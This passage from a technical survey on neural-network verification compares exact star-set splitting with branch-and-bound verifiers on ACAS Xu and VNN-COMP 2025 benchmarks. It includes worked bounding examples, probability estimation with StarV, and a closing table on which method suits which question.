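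Crossing a side usually switches one neuron, but it can switch more. Suppose the next layer has a neuron whose pre-activation is y₁. In the region of star 000, y₁ is zero everywhere and this neuron is off. Beyond the boundary of neuron 1, y₁ is positive, so both neurons switch on together. A program that switched only neuron 1 would get a pattern that no input has. Vincent and Schwager (2022), in *Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)*, prove a rule for these cases. The program goes through the layers in order and recomputes the inequality of every neuron whose boundary coincides with the side, or whose pre-activation is zero throughout the region. Gaines and Bi assume weights without such coincidences, so they always switch exactly one neuron.

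RPM can stop as soon as it finds an unsafe region. In their 2020 paper, Vincent and Schwager compared it on property 3 with an exact method that works layer by layer, using one core for each. These are the times in seconds:

| Network | Result | RPM | Layer by layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1-7 | Unsafe | 0.01 | 6.66 |
| 1-8 | Unsafe | 0.01 | 5.45 |
| 3-8 | Safe | 19.72 | 9.35 |
| 5-6 | Safe | 31.92 | 17.28 |

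The large gain on the unsafe networks probably comes more from stopping early than from moving between neighbours. Depth-first splitting can also stop early. Bak and colleagues' depth-first version took 0.7 seconds on each of these two unsafe instances, including about 0.6 seconds to start Python, while their breadth-first version took 8 and 6 seconds.

On the safe networks, RPM took about twice as long as the layer-by-layer method. One likely reason is that RPM treats each region separately. It may need one linear program per neuron for every region, although a quick bounding-box test can first remove up to 90% of the redundant inequalities. With splitting, a neuron that is stable on a large star needs no further tests on the pieces later split from that star.

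RPM also has to keep a record of the patterns it has visited, because it keeps returning to the same regions. Gaines and Bi proved that, with five inputs, regions have at most ten sides on average, so RPM reaches a typical region up to about ten times. The record takes one bit per neuron for each pattern, or about 18 megabytes for 484,555 ACAS Xu regions. That is far less than storing all the stars would take, but the record keeps growing, while the waiting list of a depth-first search has a fixed limit. Splitting never produces the same pattern twice, so it needs no such record. It is also easier to run in parallel, since RPM's threads would all have to read and update one shared record.

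The number of regions limits both ways of visiting them. Vincent and Schwager took three hours to list 244,920 regions for a network with two inputs and 1,100 hidden neurons. The network models a taxiing aircraft that uses a camera to stay on the centre line of a runway. Gaines and Bi stopped after 8 million regions on two networks with 128 neurons and eight or ten inputs, because a complete list was infeasible.

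In return, RPM provides a map of which regions are neighbours. If the inputs of interest form one connected set, the program can start inside it and never visit a region that lies outside. Vincent and Schwager used this to find all the starting states from which a simulated oscillator ends up close to its resting point. For 15 time steps, the restricted search visited 6,898 regions in 157 seconds, while the unrestricted search visited 85,217 regions in 2,280 seconds.

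The same idea could speed up the search for violating inputs once one is known. In the three-neuron example, the program would start in region 111, find the violations in 101 and 011, and stop at 110, 100 and 010 without visiting 000. But it would miss any violations in a separate part of the input set. Vincent and Schwager can rule this out only when the network has a continuous inverse, because a connected set of outputs then always comes from a connected set of inputs. The layer in the worked example has no inverse, because it maps a quarter of the square to a single point.

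## When exact splitting is the right choice

Exact splitting is a good choice when a task needs the output stars themselves, and it can compete with branch-and-bound verifiers when few inputs vary. But it often computes more than the user needs. The full list of output stars is enough to check any linear requirement on the outputs, while a user may only need to know whether one requirement holds. Branch-and-bound verifiers check only that requirement, and they now lead verification competitions.

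### Dropping branches early

A branch-and-bound verifier also divides the problem into pieces, either by fixing the signs of neurons or by cutting the input box into smaller boxes. It computes a quick, loose bound on the output for each piece. If that bound proves the piece safe, the verifier drops the piece and every activation pattern inside it. Otherwise, it splits the piece again. Exact splitting never drops a piece this way, so on a safe network it visits every pattern.

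The triangle over-approximation is a common source of loose bounds. It replaces y = ReLU(z), for z between l < 0 and u > 0, with the three inequalities y ≥ 0, y ≥ z and y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

In the three-neuron layer, for example, z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂ both range from −2 to 2 over the input square. The third inequality gives y₁ ≤ (z₁ + 2)/2 and y₂ ≤ (z₂ + 2)/2. Adding these gives y₁ + y₂ ≤ x₁ + 2, which is at most 3. If the requirement is that y₁ + y₂ stays below 3.5, this bound is enough to prove it without any split, while exact splitting still produces seven stars.

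If the limit is 2.5, a bound of 3 is too loose, so the verifier splits at neuron 1. With neuron 1 off, y₁ is 0 and y₂ is at most 2, so that piece is safe. With neuron 1 on, the bound becomes 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 1, which still reaches 3 at the corner (1, 1). Splitting this piece at neuron 2 replaces the bound with 2x₁ on one new piece and x₁ + x₂ on the other, and neither exceeds 2. The proof needs three final pieces instead of seven. Neuron 3 never needs a split because the requirement doesn't involve its output.

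How much work a verifier saves by using bounds depends on how close the outputs come to the unsafe set. When they come very close, a verifier that splits on neurons may have to fix nearly every unstable neuron as active or inactive. It then visits about as many activation patterns as exact splitting does, and the bounds it computed along the way were too loose to prove safety. Exact splitting produces the same stars regardless of how close the outputs are to the unsafe set.

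### What the early comparisons measured

In 2019, Tran and colleagues reported that exact splitting with stars was on average about 19 times faster than Reluplex on their 17 ACAS Xu problems. But the star program ran on 90 cores, and Reluplex did not run in parallel. For property 3 on network 2-8, the star program took 790 seconds on a single core, and Reluplex took 653 seconds.

The average speedup of 19 also gives each problem equal weight. In total, Reluplex took about 15,200 seconds and the star program 1,970, a speedup of less than 8, because the star program was only four times as fast on the longest problem. All 17 networks were safe, so the test doesn't show how quickly either program finds a violation.

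The 2020 comparison by Bak and colleagues was fairer. They ran their optimized exact program against Marabou, Neurify and NNV on the same laptop, using 180 instances of properties 1 to 4 and allowing 10 minutes per instance. Marabou had 12 parallel workers and their program had 12 threads. Only their program finished all 180 instances. The tools' verdicts agreed, which helps check that the code is correct.

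Neurify, which bounds the outputs with intervals and refines those bounds by splitting, was usually faster than exact splitting on the instances it finished. It was clearly faster on property 1, which is violated only if the score for "clear of conflict" exceeds 1,500. On network 1-1, that score never reaches 1, so a very coarse bound proves the property at once, while exact splitting still goes through every path.

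Excluding property 1, the exact program was generally faster on instances that took more than about two seconds. On shorter instances, Python's startup time mattered. Neurify, which is written in C++, could verify 80 instances before the exact program had started.

Bak and colleagues also ran the remaining ACAS Xu properties, each on one network. These are the times in seconds:

| Property | Network | Result | Optimized exact program | Neurify | NNV, exact mode | Marabou |
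|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1-1 | Safe | 13 | 12 | 671 | 1,969 |
| 6, first box | 1-1 | Safe | 67 | 3 | 6,230 | 12,425 |
| 6, second box | 1-1 | Safe | 76 | 1 | 7,612 | 17,755 |
| 7 | 1-9 | Unsafe | 5,948 | 804 | No result | No result |
| 8 | 2-9 | Unsafe | 0.7 | 64 | No result | No result |
| 9 | 3-3 | Safe | 88 | 393 | 12,576 | 15,235 |
| 10 | 4-5 | Safe | 12 | 1 | 457 | 2,795 |

Of the two fastest programs, Neurify is much faster on property 6 and the exact program is much faster on property 9, although both properties hold.

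The row for property 9 also shows that the implementation can determine whether exact splitting is faster than Neurify. NNV and the optimized program both use exact splitting and explored the same 338,600 paths, but NNV took about 140 times as long. Neurify was 32 times faster than NNV but more than four times slower than the optimized program.

A fifth tool, ERAN, took 318 seconds on property 9, the only ACAS Xu property it supported. It first divided the input set into 6,300 regions, a number its developers had hard-coded for this problem. The 318 seconds don't include the time they spent finding that number. The exact program also had an advantage, because Bak and colleagues chose its optimizations using the same 180 instances they then used to compare the tools.

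### How the tools rank now

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) reports results for seven tools on rented machines of equal cost. The branch-and-bound verifier α,β-CROWN used a GPU and 32 virtual cores. Bak's nnenum, which grew out of the optimized exact program, used 64 virtual cores and no GPU.

On ACAS Xu, nnenum solved all 186 instances within the limit of 116 seconds each. So did α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, which combines loose bounds with techniques from logic solvers. The benchmark therefore no longer distinguishes the leading tools, and because the scoring gave no bonus for speed, the tie doesn't show which tool was fastest.

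The next table gives the number of instances solved on ACAS Xu and eight other benchmarks. Both nnenum and NNV use stars, but neither relies on exact splitting alone.

| Benchmark | Network inputs | Instances | nnenum | NNV | α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TLLVerifyBench | 2 | 32 | 18 | 17 | 32 |
| LinearizeNN | 4 | 60 | 60 | 41 | 60 |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 186 | 186 | 110 | 186 |
| cGAN | 5 | 21 | 17 | 16 | 21 |
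| safeNLP | 30 | 1,080 | 976 | 348 | 1,080 |
| SAT ReLU | 2–100 | 100 | 44 | 18 | 100 |
| Collins RUL CNN | 400–800 | 62 | 62 | 62 | 62 |
| CORA | 784 or 3,072 | 180 | 23 | 76 | 153 |
| VGGNet16 | about 150,000 | 18 | 15 | 1 | 18 |

Having few inputs keeps the number of stars low only if the network isn't too large and the input set isn't too wide. TLLVerifyBench has the fewest inputs, but its networks have between 17,000 and 67 million parameters, and its input set is the whole square [−2, 2]². On this benchmark, nnenum found all 17 violations but proved only one of the 15 safe instances. Five other tools solved all 32 instances. Some of them can cut the input set into smaller boxes, which works well in two dimensions.

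The number of inputs that vary is a better guide to whether exact splitting is practical than the size of the network's input layer. The Collins networks, which estimate how long an aircraft part will last, have hundreds of inputs, but the robustness checks vary only 2 to 16 of them, and six of the seven tools solved every instance.

The SAT ReLU benchmark turns logic formulas into networks. Its translation is similar to the one in the NP-completeness proof, for which exact splitting produces a star for every assignment. Of the 50 formulas with no solution, nnenum proved 9 unsatisfiable and α,β-CROWN proved all 50.

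The gap on the CORA benchmark, which uses image classifiers, instead came mostly from nnenum's lack of a good search for counterexamples. The two tools proved similar numbers of instances safe, 19 for nnenum and 22 for α,β-CROWN, but α,β-CROWN found 131 violations and nnenum found only 4.

Another benchmark, ReluSplitter, targets the stable neurons that exact splitting depends on. It rewrites a network to make more neurons unstable without changing the function the network computes. This can increase the number of stars. On this benchmark, nnenum solved 24 of 220 instances and α,β-CROWN solved 171. The benchmark includes image networks as well as ACAS Xu, so the added instability explains only part of nnenum's low count.

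In the overall ranking, α,β-CROWN came first with 1,567 points out of 1,600, followed by NeuralSAT with 1,430. NNV was fifth with 796 and nnenum sixth with 740. A tool got no points for benchmarks it did not enter, and nnenum entered only 11 of the 16. It averaged 67 points on those, while NNV averaged 53 on the 15 it entered.

NNV's total also includes 100 points for CIFAR-100, a set of image classifiers. NNV reported 190 of the 200 instances as safe, but α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 29, so at least 19 of NNV's reports conflict with a counterexample. The likely source is a statistical method with only probabilistic guarantees, which NNV also used in the competition. In theory, NNV's exact mode cannot cause such conflicts. When Kaulen and colleagues allowed a rounding tolerance of 10⁻⁶ in checking counterexamples, they counted 19 of NNV's answers as wrong, and nnenum moved ahead of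 NNV.

Kaulen and colleagues observe that the best tools are converging on branch-and-bound with linear bounds computed on GPUs. For a single yes-or-no question, α,β-CROWN is the sensible first choice unless the network is small and few inputs vary.

### Estimating first and splitting on failure

Over-approximation with a single star is fast but often inconclusive. In their 2019 tests, Tran and colleagues used it to prove 14 of the 17 ACAS Xu problems, in about 6 to 14 seconds each on one core. On the larger set of 180 instances, Bak and colleagues proved only 68. The 2025 competition results imply that 45 of the 180 are violated, and no over-approximation can prove a violated property, so the method proved about half of the 135 safe instances.

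Exact splitting also handled those 68 quickly. The largest difference in time was on property 3 with network 3-3, where the single star took 1.2 seconds and exact splitting took 3.1. On these networks, a single estimate at the start saves little time. Repeating the estimate after every split can save more, because it gets tighter as the pieces get smaller.

Bak's nnenum has worked this way since 2021. It carries one over-approximating set through the rest of the network. If that set avoids the unsafe outputs, the program drops the piece. If it doesn't, the program makes the first approximated step exact, which splits the star, and repeats the check on each part. This makes exact splitting a form of branch-and-bound.

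The ACAS Xu results don't isolate nnenum's gain over exact splitting alone. Exact splitting alone took 5,948 seconds on property 7 in 2020, and nnenum took under 116 seconds in 2025, making it at least 51 times as fast. The 2025 machine had about five times as many hardware threads, so the hardware probably accounts for only part of the speedup. But property 7 is violated, so a luckier search order could also have saved much of the time.

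The VGGNet16 results are better evidence that the estimates help. This image classifier has 138 million parameters, and the instances range from changing one pixel to changing every pixel. Splitting at every unstable neuron would be infeasible for the larger changes, but nnenum solved 15 of the 18 instances.

In the competition, NNV first ran the network on sample inputs to look for violations. It then tried a coarse over-approximation, followed by a tighter one, and used exact splitting only if both failed.

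Link lets false alarms determine which steps to make exact. The method starts with a fully approximate run and works as follows:

1. Check whether the output set contains an unsafe point. If not, the network is safe.
2. Trace that point back through the network, one operation at a time.
3. If the trace reaches an allowed input, the violation is real.
4. If the trace gets stuck at an approximated neuron, that approximation created the point. Make the step for this neuron exact, recompute what follows and return to step 1.

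The point in step 4 is a spurious counterexample, an output that the over-approximation contains but the network cannot produce. Link tested the method on eight networks that control a drone's altitude, each with 12 inputs that could vary by ±0.01. Over-approximation alone could not decide any of the eight. The table gives the times in seconds for exact splitting and for the fastest version of the combined method.

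| Network | Hidden layers | Result | Exact splitting | Combined method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AC1 | 32, 16 | Safe | 13 | 12 |
| AC2 | 64, 32 | Safe | 4 | 8 |
| AC3 | 128, 64 | Safe | 159 | 87 |
| AC4 | 256, 128 | Safe | Over 3,600 | 1,556 |
| AC5 | 32, 16, 8 | Unsafe | 1.5 | 3.6 |
| AC6 | 64, 32, 16 | Unsafe | 5 | 8 |
| AC7 | 128, 64, 32 | Safe | 140 | 314 |
| AC8 | 256, 128, 64 | Unsafe | 94 | 287 |

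The combined method was faster on three networks, and on AC4 it found an answer that exact splitting could not find within an hour. On the other five, it took roughly 1.4 to 3 times as long as exact splitting. On AC7 it needed fewer checks, 45 instead of 88, but was still slower because the variables and constraints added for approximated neurons make each check harder.

With a variation of ±0.1, exact splitting finished only AC1, which took 38 minutes, and the combined method finished none of the eight. The wider input set raised the number of stars for AC1 from 25 to 2,660, although its network has only 48 hidden neurons.

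Link used the solver Z3 on a single core, so the times are much longer than they would be in a program like nnenum. AC1 took almost a second per star, compared with about a millisecond in the ACAS Xu runs by Bak and colleagues. The number of stars doesn't depend on the solver's speed, so it is more useful than the times for judging other programs.

### Tasks that need the pieces

The 2025 tool StarV, by Tran and colleagues, uses the output stars to compute the probability of a violation, which a yes-or-no verdict doesn't provide. It gives the predicate variables a Gaussian distribution limited to the input set, and the resulting star is called a ProbStar. The violating regions of different stars overlap only on boundaries, which have zero probability, so the probability of a violation is the sum of the regions' probabilities.

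In the three-neuron example, the inputs with y₁ + y₂ ≥ 1.6 fill 11% of the square, so the probability of a violation would be 0.11 if every input were equally likely. If the inputs follow a Gaussian distribution, the program has to integrate the density over each region instead of measuring the region's area.

For property 3 on network 1-7, all 500 output stars are unsafe, and StarV gives a violation probability of 0.9866. This is the entire probability of the input set, so practically every allowed input violates the property. The missing 1.3% belongs to inputs outside the set. (Five independent Gaussian variables all stay within three standard deviations of their means with this same probability, 0.9973⁵.)

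Property 2 on network 1-6 is harder. StarV found 376,352 output stars, 80,621 of them with violations, and a total probability of 9.07 × 10⁻⁶. This took 1,287 seconds on 16 cores. nnenum took only 1.6 seconds to find a single violation.

Tran and colleagues also estimated the probability by random sampling. Ten million samples gave four violations, a probability of 4 × 10⁻⁷, while StarV's result implies about 90 violations. Chance can't explain a gap that large. One possible cause is the integration. A Gaussian's probability over a polytope generally has no exact formula, and small errors could add up over 80,621 regions whose probabilities average only about 10⁻¹⁰. Even if the stars are exact, the probability computed from them may not be, so it is worth checking against sampling where possible.

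StarV can save time by discarding any star whose probability falls below a threshold. With a threshold of 10⁻⁵, the same problem took 228 seconds and left 4,874 output stars. But the discarded stars could all be unsafe, so this run shows only that the probability of an unsafe output lies between 3.9 × 10⁻⁶ and 0.054. The upper limit is almost 6,000 times the value from the full computation.

A better shortcut would be to discard only the pieces that a loose bound proves safe, since they add nothing to the sum. In this example, 295,731 of the output stars are safe. The same shortcut works for building the full set of violating inputs, because a safe piece contains none. Both tasks need exact pieces only where violations occur.

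Measuring the error of an over-approximation requires the exact result. Tran and colleagues compared exact and approximate results on the digit classifier with 140 neurons. Before running out of memory, exact splitting proved that a change of 0.0058 to the pixel values was harmless. Zonotopes could prove this only for a change of 0.0046, and the single-star method only for 0.0048. Without the exact result, it would be unclear whether the limit of 0.0048 came from the network or the method.

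Exact splitting reached the one-hour time limit on four larger classifiers, with 250 to 4,000 neurons. It can still measure an approximation's error on small networks, but that error may be quite different on large ones.

### Choosing a method

The table starts with the question because the choice between the methods depends more on the question than on the network. "Few inputs" means that up to about five inputs vary, and "small network" means up to several hundred neurons. Both limits are rough because they come mostly from ACAS Xu. An input set is narrow enough if random inputs from it soon stop producing new activation patterns.

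| Question | Inputs that vary | Input set | Method to try |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a violation? | Any number | Any size | Random inputs and adversarial attacks, then branch-and-bound |
| Is the network safe? | Few, small network | Narrow | Branch-and-bound, or exact splitting with estimates, as in nnenum |
| Is the network safe? | Few | Wide, or a large network | Branch-and-bound, preferably cutting the input set |
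| Is the network safe? | Dozens or more | Any size | Branch-and-bound |
| Which inputs cause violations, and how likely are they? | Few, small network | Narrow | Exact splitting, dropping pieces that an estimate proves safe |
| What exactly can the network output, or how loose is an approximation? | Few, small network | Narrow | Exact splitting without dropping any pieces |
| Any of the last three questions | Dozens or more | Very narrow | Exact splitting with a time limit; if it fails, sampling for probabilities and over-approximation for the output range |
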